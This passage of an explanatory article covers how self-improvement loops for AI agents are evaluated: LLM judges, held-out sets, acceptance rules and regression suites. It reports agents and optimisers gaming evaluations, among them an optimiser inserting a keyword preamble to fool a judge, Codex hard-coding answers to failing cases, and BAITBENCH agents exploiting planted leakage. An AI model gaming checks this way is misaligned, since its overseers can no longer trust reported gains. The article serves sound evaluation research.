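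This can happen easily. If experts rate four hypothetical repositories 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a lenient judge rates them 4, 4, 5 and 4, the judge is off by 1.25 on average. A judge that always answers 3 is off by only 0.5. Checking that the ratings differ from one another would catch the constant answer.

In the case of the inverted label, the judge correctly followed a label that was wrong. A program that converted reviewers' feedback into reference labels searched for a particular piece of text and recorded "no violation" when it was missing, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. It therefore labelled an agreement that lacked mandatory tax clauses as compliant. The agent correctly flagged the missing clauses, the judge counted this as a false alarm, and the optimiser removed the false alarm by deleting the tax rules from the agent's prompt. In a one-off evaluation, the bad label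 would have made the judge mark one correct answer wrong, but in the loop it left the agent with no tax rules for any contract.

One judge compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers and gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms. The optimiser found this keyword flaw without help and edited the prompt so that every explanation opened with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects did not change. The edit broke no rule, and a progress chart would have shown it as a large improvement.

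### Six attempts to repair the judge

Wahi first tried to improve the code-quality judge. Over six rounds, the loop changed the judge's prompt and measured how often the judge's score exactly matched the reference.

| Round | Change | Exact agreement | Repositories matched | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 25 of 54 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions, to reduce leniency | 44.4% | 24 | 0.69 |
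| 3 | Score limits for code that leaks memory | 46.3% | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for a second kind of leak | 42.6% | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale before score | 51.9% | 28 | 0.57 |

Four rounds of edits to the rubric's content brought no improvement. Round 6 kept the rubric's wording and changed only the order of the output. A language model writes its output in sequence, so if the format asks for the score first, the model commits to a number and then justifies it. When the rationale comes first, the score can depend on it. Wahi concludes more generally that a model may ignore a rubric but has to follow a fixed output order.

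That lesson is plausible, but it rests on small numbers. Round 6 matched five more repositories than round 5 and only three more than the original prompt. Even in the most favourable case, where five repositories moved into agreement and none moved out, chance would produce a result that lopsided about 6% of the time. Putting the rationale first is still worth doing because it takes almost no effort. But better agreement on a fixed set of repositories doesn't show that the judge stays reliable when a search optimizes against its scores.

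### Fixed checks that overrule the judge

Wahi's remedy is to let the judge advise and fixed checks decide. The system, called PROCTOR, divides the loop among four roles. A Critic diagnoses failures, an Optimizer drafts an edit to the prompt, and a Teacher, which is itself a model judge, grades the text of the edit. None of these three has any tools. The fourth, the Orchestrator, runs the tests and applies the edits. Each edit goes through three steps:

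1. Mechanical checks reject it if it adds more than one example, changes more than two instructions (five for an approved restructuring), tells the agent to read files or run commands, or breaks the prompt's output format.
2. The Teacher decides, among other things, whether it states a general rule or memorises test cases.
3. The Orchestrator applies it, runs the tests again, and restores the old prompt if the pass rate has fallen.

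The Teacher can block an edit that passed the mechanical checks but can't approve one that failed them. This order also saves computation. In the one run with full records, the exchange between Critic, Optimizer and Teacher used about 15,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), while the tests used about 45 million.

Wahi reports that these gates stopped or reversed 13 edits. The Teacher had approved six of them, which then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. This is a good reason not to accept an edit on a model's approval alone. Of the other seven, two exceeded a limit of one example, even though the Optimizer's own instructions allowed three. Another was the gutted rubric, although Wahi says elsewhere that only a human audit caught it.

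A larger gap in the design is that the pass rate determines whether an edit that survives the first two steps is kept, and on the contract suites a model judge helps determine what passes. Unless the Teacher objected, the keyword preamble could get through all three steps, because it was a small edit in a valid format that raised the pass rate. The pass rate on a held-out set graded by the same judge would have risen too. None of the mechanical checks tests whether a label is right.

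The report has obvious weaknesses as evidence. It has one author, all its agents and judges come from one model family, and each figure comes from a single run on internal systems that outsiders can't inspect. Most suites have fewer than 20 cases. On the largest, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the cases the loop used and 10.5 on those it held out, but the held-out gain amounts to two cases out of 19. Humans scored only 15 of the 54 repositories, and a model tuned to their scores supplied the other 39, so the six rounds mostly measure how well one model agrees with another. Wahi also leaves the comparison with an ordinary optimiser to a companion paper. These weaknesses hardly affect the three incidents, since one occurrence is enough to show that each can happen, but they make the percentages a poor guide to what another team should expect.

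### Judges under pressure

Controlled experiments find the same failures. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) reports a simple search in which a model wrote eight Python programs per round for 12 rounds, building each time on the best two. Half of the score came from visible tests and half from a widely used judge, set up as its documentation recommends. One task was to merge intervals that overlap or touch. In two runs of 96 programs each, 90 and 93 programs scored at least 0.8 out of 1 while failing hidden tests. The winning program merged (1, 2) with (3, 4), which don't touch, and the judge gave it full marks, citing the faulty line as a reason.

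The gap appeared in the first round, so repeated search wasn't needed to expose the flaw. The programs were based on a misreading of the task that the judge shared. When Gozel asked the judge to solve the task itself, it succeeded in one of three attempts. A smaller model succeeded in all three, and when it served as the judge, only 4 of 96 programs scored high but failed the hidden tests. Two of Gozel's four tasks showed no gap because the programs were correct from the start. Gozel is founding a company that assesses evaluators, and so has a commercial interest in the problem.

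Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small model on school mathematics using its own verdicts as the reward. The share of answers it judged correct rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that really were correct stayed near 0.20. If *a* is the true accuracy, *f* the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and *m* the share of right answers it rejects, the judge overstates accuracy by

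(1 − *a*)*f* − *am*

The gap cannot exceed 1 − *a*, where *a* is accuracy, so a judge is most dangerous when most outputs are wrong. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's reasoning. With reasoning allowed, accuracy started at 84% and the gap was only 9 points.

The obvious repairs did little. When Zhou told the judge to work through the problem with the answer in view, it still accepted 72% of wrong answers, so asking for reasons before the verdict does not protect against a search. A panel of judges from three model families, all of which had to agree, accepted 55%. Making the judge commit to its own answer before it used the candidate's cut the share of wrong answers accepted to 1.2%. Gozel found that this method removed every false success on the interval task. On a second task, where the judge's own answer was wrong, false successes out of 96 rose from 37 to 50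 and from 41 to 75. The method also works only for questions with one right answer, which rules out most explanations and contract edits.

A stronger judge can reduce reward hacking, but it doesn't fix an incomplete rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer medical questions and examined the rubric points each model had newly won. Under a weak judge, the share of these points that a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected grew from 39% to 65% during training. Under a strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. However, when leading models graded answers with the rubric, they preferred the trained model's on 85.8% of prompts, while without it they preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and the trained model's answers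 had become longer and less accurate.

A second, stronger judge can't always expose the problem either. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that models trained against judges that reason before grading also scored well with a stronger judge, by writing outputs that misled it too.

Loops that edit prompts have the advantage that people can read the result. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) ran a prompt optimiser against deliberately flawed rewards. True quality generally fell, but the prompts that caused frequent cheating often described the trick in plain words. Deleting those passages reduced the cheating and raised true quality. The conditions were favourable, since most runs told the optimiser to look for exploits and the model that cleaned up the prompts knew which exploit to remove. Still,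 anyone who read Wahi's optimised prompt would have had a good chance of noticing the preamble.

### Distilling experts into a formula

Google Cloud's alternative to a live judge is a formula fitted to experts' choices between pairs of outputs. It belongs to a family of methods, based on the Bradley–Terry model, that turn such choices into a score for each item. *Edu-QuRating* (2026), a project that rates educational web pages, trains a model to predict such a score from the text, so a new page gets a rating without any new comparisons. The project presents each training pair in both orders, because judges tend to favour a position. But its comparisons come from a language model, so the fitted score can inherit that model's biases. Fitting to experts' choices avoids this but takes up the experts' time.

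Wording can affect a fixed formula's score only through the features the formula measures, but an optimiser can still game those features. Suppose experts compare explanations of 50 to 200 words and tend to prefer the fuller ones, so the fitted formula awards 0.8 points per hundred words. An optimiser that writes 2,000 words then earns 16 points for length, compared with 1.6 for the longest explanation the experts saw. Limiting each feature to the range the experts saw prevents this, but a formula that counts standard legal terms would still have rewarded Wahi's preamble.

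Google Cloud offers no measurements comparing such a formula with a live judge, but related evidence suggests that optimisers can exploit distilled scores too. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on reward models, which developers also commonly fit to preferences. In that research, true quality rose and then fell as optimisation continued. Experts can compare the loop's latest outputs and refit the weights, but scores from before and after a refit are not comparable.

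### When a judge can guide the loop

The first test of a judge is whether it can do the task. In Gozel's version, the judge attempts each task three times, and checks it never sees mark the attempts. This test cost about 15 pence for the larger model and predicted where committing first would help and where it would hurt. For work without a single right answer, the best standard for a judge is how well two experts agree. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) compares its judge's agreement with each of two people to their agreement with each other. If two contract lawyers agree on 75% of cases, it makes little sense to require 90% from a judge. One study in Gupta and Joshi's review gives a rough idea of the accuracy required. Judges that were right at most 81% of the time left a model worse than it started, while judges that were right at least 92% of the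 time improved it.

Measuring a judge's accuracy before a run isn't enough, because optimisation changes the outputs it has to grade. Yang and colleagues had a stronger judge grade the same answers every 20 training steps. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. They looked at how the gap changed rather than how large it was, because a constant bias in either judge can shift a curve but can't make one fall while the other rises. A loop can compare its judge's scores with a small sample of expert grades in the same way, and stop when the two diverge.

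A judge that passes these tests can reasonably choose between candidates, provided that failing a mechanical check still rules a candidate out. The judge should be limited to advising if it can't do the task itself, if wording alone can raise its scores, or if there is no independent measure to compare it with. As an adviser, it can still sort failures and pick out which changes a person should read first. Melnyk and Dai (2026), in *Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent*, describe a Google tool that works this way, with a person approving each change. They advise trusting differences between runs more than any single score. This helps with noise and constant bias, but not with cases like Wahi's, where the jump from 23.1% to 80.0% was itself a difference between runs.

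Their other suggestion, to turn the worry into one narrow question, is more useful. In their example, a travel agent kept ignoring changes that users made mid-conversation. A general judge gave one of these conversations 0.80 because it passed four of five criteria. A separate judge that checked only whether the agent had honoured the change failed it. After a three-sentence fix to the agent's instructions, the share of ignored changes fell from 21% to 5%, though the test used only 25 simulated conversations.

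## Held-out data and the rule for accepting a change

A loop that keeps the highest-scoring candidate selects for luck as well as quality, even when its scoring function is perfect. The usual protection is to divide the test cases into three sets.

The first set supplies the optimiser's feedback signal. The second supplies the selection signal, and the optimiser has no access to it. A person runs a final test on the third set once, after the loop has stopped, to measure how good the winner is. That score is trustworthy only because it has not influenced any choice. If a developer dislikes the result, changes the system and runs the test again, the third set becomes another selection set.

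### The Quran experiment with hidden cases

In the first Quran study, where Codex memorised answers, Askarbekuly and colleagues used the same 258 recordings for practice and for scoring, and each failure report included the correct verses. Much of Codex's lead over Claude came late. Its final average was 0.007 (lower is better), against 0.078 for Claude, but after 13 experiments, about where the Claude runs stopped, its programs still scored between 0.026 and 0.044. Codex then added special cases for the remaining failures, including a rule that matched one garbled transcript to its answer.

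The team changed four things for the second study. It held back 107 recordings and gave the agents the other 151. It also removed the correct answers from the failure reports, told both agents that hidden recordings existed, and started every run in a fresh folder with no access to other runs. The loop still kept or discarded changes by their practice scores, so the hidden recordings served as a final test.

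| Run | Practice score | Held-out score | Held-out score without the rejection part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | 0.044 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Claude 2 | 0.098 | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| Claude 3 | 0.066 | 0.131 | 0.131 |
| Codex 1 | 0.008 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| Codex 2 | 0.045 | 0.588 | 0.088 |
| Codex 3 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.079 |

The core method in Codex's programs transferred to new recordings better than Claude's, although after the first study the team had expected Codex's programs to do badly on them. On identifying verses and dividing the words among them, Codex averaged 0.085 and Claude 0.121 (lower is better). Codex's extra work on the practice cases neither improved nor worsened its results on the hidden ones.

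The total scores give the opposite ranking, with Codex at 0.251 and Claude at 0.121, and a single recording accounts for the difference. The score adds three error rates, one of which is the share of non-recitation recordings that a program fails to reject. The hidden set had only two such recordings, so each was worth half a point, and one Codex program accepted one of them. The team also counts as confirmed its prediction that Codex's scores would worsen more than Claude's between practice and hidden recordings. Codex's worsened by 0.231 on average and Claude's by 0.052, but without that one recording Codex's figure would be 0.064. One failure in two cases is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. A scoring function that includes a rare kind of case therefore needs many examples of it, or that part of the score should be reported separately.

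The study can't separate the effects of the four changes. But removing the answers from the failure reports left the agents with little to memorise, so the announcement about hidden recordings may have done the least to stop them memorising.

The team later chose the agent-written program with the best held-out score and put it into its product. It scored 0.079, compared with 0.760 for the program it replaced, which engineers had refined by hand over months. The tenfold difference needs the same correction as before, because 0.5 of the old program's score came from one wrongly accepted recording. On the rest of the task, the new program is about three times better. The team acknowledges that choosing the program this way means the held-out recordings can no longer serve as its final test, so an unbiased score for the program would require new recordings.

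### Shortcuts that survive a careless split

Hidden cases protect against memorising only if they differ from the practice cases in the way future cases will. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, built three prediction tasks to test this. In one of them, every row of data belongs to an entity such as a user or a device, and the number to predict is

value = learnable signal + the entity's own offset + noise

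Nothing in the other data predicts the offset. But the public test set contains the same entities as the training data, so an agent can estimate an entity's offset by averaging its known values. This gives an excellent public score but fails on a hidden set of new entities. The second task has near-duplicate rows in the training and public test data. In the third, the labels are coin flips, so no method can do better than 50% without cheating.

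Seven agents, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, worked on these tasks in a loop like autoresearch. Two model judges classed 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. Half of the runs included an instruction warning against duplicates, overlapping entities and similar shortcuts, and the rate was 54.0% in those runs and 60.2% in the others. With the warning, GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8. Asking the agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it barely changed the rate (55.6% without, 56.3% with).

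The hidden set exposed the shortcuts much more effectively than the warning prevented them. On the first two tasks, runs classed as hacking had a median error 1.005 higher on the hidden set than on the public one, compared with 0.012 higher for the other runs. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so this doesn't independently confirm their verdicts, but the gap is far too large to be noise. The 57.1% shouldn't be generalized to ordinary tasks, because Prasad and colleagues planted the shortcuts.

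A random split of the rows would have hidden the problem, since most entities would have ended up on both sides. Whoever builds the held-out set has to keep related cases together, such as all the rows from one user or all the questions about one document. The right grouping depends on how the system will be used. If a product will serve only its existing users, knowing their offsets is useful, and a test on new users would underrate the product. The Quran team split its data by recording, and only nine people supplied the practice recordings. Some of them probably supplied held-out recordings too, so the held-out scores are weak evidence of how well the programs handle new reciters.

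### How a hidden score leaks

Even a well-chosen hidden set becomes less hidden with use, because every score from it and every decision to keep or discard a candidate reveals some information about its cases.

Suppose a hidden test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions whose correct answers were set by coin flips. An optimiser submits 100 random answer sheets and gets a score for each. It reverses every sheet that scored below 50%, then combines all 100 by majority vote. The combined sheet will get about 60% of the hidden questions right, and one built from 400 sheets will get about 69%. The optimiser had no access to the questions or the answers, and it would score about 50% on new questions.

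Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied how accurate scores remain when many candidates are tested on the same held-out data, as on the public leaderboards of Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions. If all the candidates are fixed before anyone sees a score, the error grows very slowly with their number. With 1,000 test cases, for example, we can be 95% sure that one candidate's score is within 4.3 points of the truth, or that the scores of 100 candidates are all within 6.4 points. If each candidate can depend on earlier scores, the worst-case error of an ordinary leaderboard grows with the square root of the number of candidates.

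Their remedy, the Ladder, reveals less. The organiser fixes a step size *η*, say two points. If a submission beats the best score so far by more than *η*, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of *η*. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, so the competitor learns only that the submission wasn't a clear improvement.

The proof bounds how much a competitor could have learned from the published scores. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so there can be only about 1/*η* improvements. A list of when each improvement came and what the new score was captures everything the Ladder has published, and it takes roughly (1/*η* + 2) log(4*k*/*η*) bits. This limits how many candidates the published scores could have led to, so the ordinary bound for fixed candidates can be extended to cover all of them. The resulting error is at most on the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), where *n* is the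 number of test cases.

The Ladder's numerical guarantee is of little use to a small loop. With 100 submissions, a five-point step and 1,000 cases, the formula guarantees only that the published score is within roughly 40 points of the true one. With 100,000 cases, the margin is still 8 or 9 points. The Ladder did far better in practice than this worst-case bound. In Blum and Hardt's tests, it showed only a small bias under a deliberate attack, and its leaderboard for a real Kaggle competition barely differed from the usual one. An improvement loop can apply the same idea by telling the optimiser whether its candidate was accepted on the hidden set, but never how far a rejected candidate fell short.

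Some loops need more feedback than that. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, describes Thresholdout, a method that compares a candidate's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two roughly agree, Thresholdout returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing new about the held-out data. If they don't, the candidate has probably overfitted, so Thresholdout returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget *B*. When the budget reaches zero, the held-out set can no longer be used.

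The noise limits how much any single test case can affect the answers, a property known as differential privacy. The paper's bound on that influence is 2*B*/(*σn*), where *B* is the number of overfitting warnings, *σ* is the amount of noise and *n* is the number of test cases. Doubling the warnings at the same level of protection therefore requires twice the noise or twice the cases. The method grew out of *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), which dealt with the general problem of choosing new questions based on earlier answers.

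### How large chance gains are

The size of a chance gain depends on the number of test cases as well as the number of candidates. Suppose the current version passes 70% of 100 test cases. The standard error of the pass rate, meaning its typical chance variation, is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 points. Now suppose the optimiser tries 50 changes that only reshuffle which cases happen to pass. The highest of 50 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of these changes will look about 2.25 × 4.6 ≈ 10 points better. With 1,000 cases, the standard error is 1.4 points and the apparent gain is about 3 points.

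| Test cases | Best of 5 worthless changes | Best of 50 | Best of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +5.3 points | +10.3 | +13.9 |
| 1,000 | +1.7 | +3.3 | +4.4 |
| 10,000 | +0.5 | +1.0 | +1.4 |

Adding cases helps more than trying fewer changes. Using ten times as many cases cuts the false gain to about a third, while trying 50 changes instead of 500 removes only about a quarter of it. Real changes usually leave most answers the same, which makes chance gains smaller than these.

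In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had small language models rewrite their own instructions, and kept a rewrite whenever it scored better on a fixed selection set. They also measured true quality on 600 separate cases. The final selection score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection cases, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. GEPA, a popular prompt optimiser, had the same problem. When it started from a good prompt and selected on 16 cases, its scores rose by 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

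Larger test sets don't remove the problem when the gains are tiny. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, let one agent redesign an image classifier over about 100 experiments. In one long stretch, the agent kept 6 of 29 changes, with an average gain of 0.17 points on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The standard CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so at 95% accuracy the standard error is 0.22 points, which is larger than the average gain. Several training settings the agent tuned on CIFAR-10 had the opposite effect on a larger model and a harder set of images. That may reflect a real difference between the two problems, but either way a gain measured in one setting needs checking before it is applied in another.

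### What the acceptance rule needs

If a loop keeps every change that raises the score, it will keep about half of all worthless changes. The simplest protection is to require a minimum gain, which should depend on the number of candidates. In the example with 1,000 cases, the best of 50 worthless changes beats a three-point minimum more often than not. To limit this to one batch in 20, the minimum must be about 4.5 points. Most genuine improvements are smaller than that, so the loop needs a more precise measurement to avoid rejecting them too.

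In a paired comparison, both versions run on the same cases, and only the cases where their results differ count. Suppose three candidates each gain five points on 100 cases. The first fixes five cases and breaks none. If fixes and breaks were equally likely, as they are for a worthless change, a result at least that good would occur 3% of the time. The chance is 13% for the second candidate, which fixes nine and breaks four, and 25% for the third, which fixes 20 and breaks 15. The evidence is therefore much better for the first candidate than for the third.

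Pairing also reduces the number of evaluations needed. Suppose a developer wants to accept a worthless change at most 5% of the time and detect a true three-point gain 80% of the time. This takes about 2,800 cases per version if each version runs on its own random cases, but about 700 if both run on the same cases and their results differ on 10% of them.

An agent can also succeed on one attempt at a case and fail on the next, so repeated runs are necessary. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) describes an optimiser that retested its best prompt and got a score 4.2 points lower. It concluded that it could trust only consistent improvements of three to five points. To save computing time, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, ran each experiment once and repeated it twice only if the first result looked promising. Their system also recorded its prediction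 before each run and could not edit it later. A loop that copies this staged approach should judge a candidate by the two repeats alone, because a first run that scored three points too high by luck would raise the average of all three runs by one point.

Repeated runs don't correct for luck in the choice of cases, so the loop has to test the winning change on fresh ones. A worthless change has an expected gain of zero on cases that played no part in choosing it, however many rivals it beat. Hu and Tang scored the original instruction and the latest one on 64 unused cases. This took a tenth of the run's evaluation budget, removed the average bias in the reported gain, and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still as large as many real gains, and they estimate that confirming a gain of a few points would take a few hundred cases. If the loop reuses the same held-out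 cases after every accepted change, information about them also begins to leak into its choices.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) describes a paired test that can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The candidate's score starts at 1, grows by half for every case it fixes and shrinks by half for every case it breaks. The loop accepts the candidate if the score reaches 20. A candidate that is no better than the current version has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever being accepted, even if the loop checks the score after every case. Eight fixes and no breaks are enough (1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6), but the candidate that fixed five and broke none would have to be tested on more cases.

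In ZayxShawn's tests with no real improvement available, keeping every change that raised the score led to 13 to 21 accepted changes per run, of which 72% to 100% were false gains. The betting rule accepted almost nothing. But its guarantee covers one candidate at a time, so a run with 100 worthless candidates could still accept about five. *TAME* (2026), which compares several such rules, describes one called SGM that spreads a single error budget over the whole run. Dividing the 5% equally among 100 candidates would raise ZayxShawn's target from 20 to 2,000, which takes 19 fixes in a row to reach.

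Acceptance rules can also take cost into account. Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, describes a research agent that can propose changes to its own prompts, tools and notes. A fixed program that the agent can't edit tests each proposal on one set of tasks open to the loop and another held out from it. The program rejects a proposal that lowers the score on either set by more than 0.03 or costs more than 1.5 times as much to run. It holds any gain above 0.3 for a person to inspect, since a jump that large may well be an error. In the one full test of this program, the agent had added four lessons to its notes. Its score on the open tasks rose from 0.927 to 0.944, but it cost 2.02 times as much to run, so the program rejected the change.

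That decision was probably also right because a gain of 0.017 from a single run is within the gate's allowance for noise. The held-out tasks couldn't have helped, since both versions got full marks on them. The rule as Ganesan describes it limits losses but doesn't require a gain. A change that lost 0.02 would pass, and ten such changes in a row would lose 0.2 unless the gate also compared each new version with the original.

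### Do stricter rules improve the whole run?

The evidence is mixed on whether a loop with fewer false acceptances ends with a better system. Hu and Tang tested a paired test, a threshold calibrated on earlier runs, and a rule that chose a winner on half of the cases and confirmed it on the other half. None of them beat accepting every change that raised the score. On a task of sorting questions into categories, the paired test lost 7 points of real improvement with one model and 12 with another.

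Small selection sets explain part of this. On 16 cases, the weakest result a paired test at the 5% level can accept is five fixes and no breaks, an apparent gain of 31 points. Hu and Tang suggest another reason. The simple policy may contain a hidden margin, because when luck inflates a version's score, its successors have to beat that inflated score.

Other studies find that stricter rules do raise final scores. *SAGE* (2026) accepts a change only if it shows a gain, passes a paired test and doesn't break too many cases that used to work. According to *TAME*, this rule beat the simple policy in all 20 settings tested. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) reports that a rule controlling errors across rounds ended with higher scores than either SGM or ZayxShawn's test. These studies use different tasks and data, so they don't settle whether stricter rules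 generally raise final scores.

A larger selection set helped in some of Hu and Tang's experiments and did no clear harm in the others. Going from 16 cases to 256 raised the real gain on the question-sorting task from 13.7 points to 24.2 for their smaller model, though it made no clear difference on school mathematics. A developer who wants the best possible prompt and will test it properly at the end can reasonably use a loose rule with many cases. The argument for a strict rule is stronger when each accepted change is deployed, because every false gain then affects users.

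### Hidden grades in AIDE²

The most ambitious test of hidden scores is AIDE², a system that improves an AI research agent by rewriting the agent's code. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on tasks such as training a model or solving a scheduling puzzle. It sees a public score for each attempt and submits one solution per task after spending a fixed dollar budget. The system scores that solution on private data, and the agent's grade is the average over all tasks and several repeats. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the earlier versions and their grades and proposes a new version. A fixed rule keeps the version with the highest grade.

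The research agent never sees the private scores, so it can't tune its solutions to them. Because the budget is fixed, a version also can't earn a higher grade just by using more resources. In eight days, the system produced 100 versions, including the original, and accepted seven changes. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of a commercial agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four changes.

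The research agent cannot see the grade, but the agent that rewrites the research agent sees every result and can gradually adapt to the private data. The rule for keeping a version also requires no minimum gain. The seven gains average about 0.011 each, and Srikanth and colleagues warn that one noisy comparison could send the rest of the search in the wrong direction. Four outside benchmarks that were not used in the run provide better evidence. The table gives each result with its standard error, and higher is better on all four.

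| Benchmark | Original agent | Version 47 | Version 85 (final) | Engineers' agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 ± 33 | 1,713 ± 26 | 1,790 ± 9 | 1,511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |
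| FML-Bench (research code) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

The final version beat the original on all four by at least two and a half standard errors, so the improvement clearly extends beyond the tasks used to select it. It also cheated less on a separate group of tasks. Its lead over the engineers' agent is clear in the programming contests, but it is about one standard error on MLE-Bench and less than that on FML-Bench. In weather forecasting the lead is large but comes from three runs of one task.

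The system accepted two more changes after version 47, each with a higher grade than the last. Outside the selection tasks, they clearly improved scores only in the programming contests. Scores on the other three benchmarks changed by less than their standard errors, and two of them fell.

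## Regression suites and the detection of lost abilities

An acceptance rule can confirm that a gain is real and still let through a change that broke something else. Regression suites are meant to find such losses. *VERSE* (2026) reports 18 runs in which an optimiser edited an agent's harness. The edits it submitted fixed 148 validation tasks and broke 134. A score that counts only the total would show only the net gain of 14 tasks.

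Aiming each edit at a known failure doesn't prevent regressions. In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, Melcer and colleagues (2026) had small language models revise their own instructions after seeing their failures. The revisions raised the score when the team had planted bad rules that caused many failures, but lowered it when the instructions were already sound. Most of the drop came from rewriting the line that controlled the length and format of answers.

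### How the suite differs from the score and the held-out set

In Anthropic's guide to agent evaluations, a regression suite answers the question "Does the agent still handle all the tasks it used to?" The current version of the agent should therefore pass nearly every test in the suite. The tests behind the score usually start with a low pass rate because they cover things the agent can't yet do. Once the agent passes some of them reliably, the guide suggests moving those tests into the regression suite.

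Suppose a loop is improving how a customer-service agent answers billing questions. The score is the share of practice billing questions the agent gets right, and the held-out set contains other billing questions. Neither set of questions covers cancellations, so a change that improves billing answers but makes the agent worse at cancellations will look like a success on both.

Letting the optimiser see part of the regression suite can help. In *VERSE*, optimisers that could revise their own working methods began to check drafts against tasks the current harness already solved. They did this in 34 of 81 draft tests, compared with 2 of 89 for optimisers with fixed methods. Finding a breakage in a draft wastes less computation than having a candidate rejected. The decision to accept a change should still depend partly on regression cases the optimiser can't see.

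### What belongs in the suite

A regression suite naturally starts with the work people rely on every day. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a small, frozen set of core workflows and past failures whenever the model, the prompts or the underlying documents change. The new outputs are compared with earlier ones to find new factual errors, weaker refusals, leaks of sensitive data and worse bias, but the text doesn't have to be identical.

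Rare but serious cases have to be chosen deliberately, because a random sample can easily miss them. If one conversation in 500 involves suspected fraud, a suite of 200 randomly chosen conversations has a 67% chance of containing none. It would then fail to detect an agent that handles every fraud case badly. A developer can add 50 fraud cases by hand and report their pass rate separately.

An agent is especially likely to lose its ability to refuse in a loop that rewards completed tasks, because each refusal counts as a task not done. The suite needs requests that the agent should refuse, along with similar but harmless requests that it should carry out. Otherwise an agent that refuses everything would pass. Anthropic had the same problem when testing whether its chatbot searches the web at the right times. Testing only questions that require a search can produce an agent that searches for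 almost everything, so the team added questions that the model should answer from memory.

A change can also keep every answer correct but make each one take twice as long. Anthropic's guide recommends tracking delay, token use and cost per task on a fixed set of tasks. These measurements show how much slower or more expensive a change makes the system, but someone still has to decide whether the change is worth it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the company lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning in March 2026, after internal tests showed that this slightly reduced intelligence and made waits much shorter. Anthropic thought this was a good trade, but users disagreed, and the company reversed the change a month later.

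Finally, the suite should include past failures. Course material from Anthropic recommends turning every incident in live use into a permanent test. In its example, someone shortens the standing instructions for an insurer's coding agent and removes a line that forbids logging the contents of responses. The line looks redundant because another check already blocks fields marked as personal data. The agent then logs a whole response, including a customer's name and phone number in a free-text field. The other check misses them because none of the fields is marked, but a regression test for the deleted instruction catches the leak. An automated loop that shortens prompts to save tokens could easily make the same edit.

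Turning an incident into a test is harder for an agent than for ordinary software, because repeating the steps may not repeat the failure. The model's answers vary, and the data the agent's tools read may have changed. *Chronicle* (2026) describes a method that records the model calls and tool calls in the failed run. The test runs the new code at chosen points and supplies the recorded responses everywhere else. On six recorded failures, these tests flagged every version that lacked the fix and accepted harmless edits. However, a recording can't show what would have happened if the agent had made a different choice.

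### Why a clean result may prove little

Small losses take a surprisingly large suite to detect. Suppose the current version passes 90% of cases and a change lowers the true rate to 88%. A developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the drop, and a false alarm no more than 5% of the time when nothing has changed. The number of cases each version must run is

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.12) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 3,000

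The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. The middle term adds the chance variation of the two pass rates, and 0.02 is the size of the drop. Because the formula divides by the square of the drop, detecting a drop half as large takes roughly four times as many cases.

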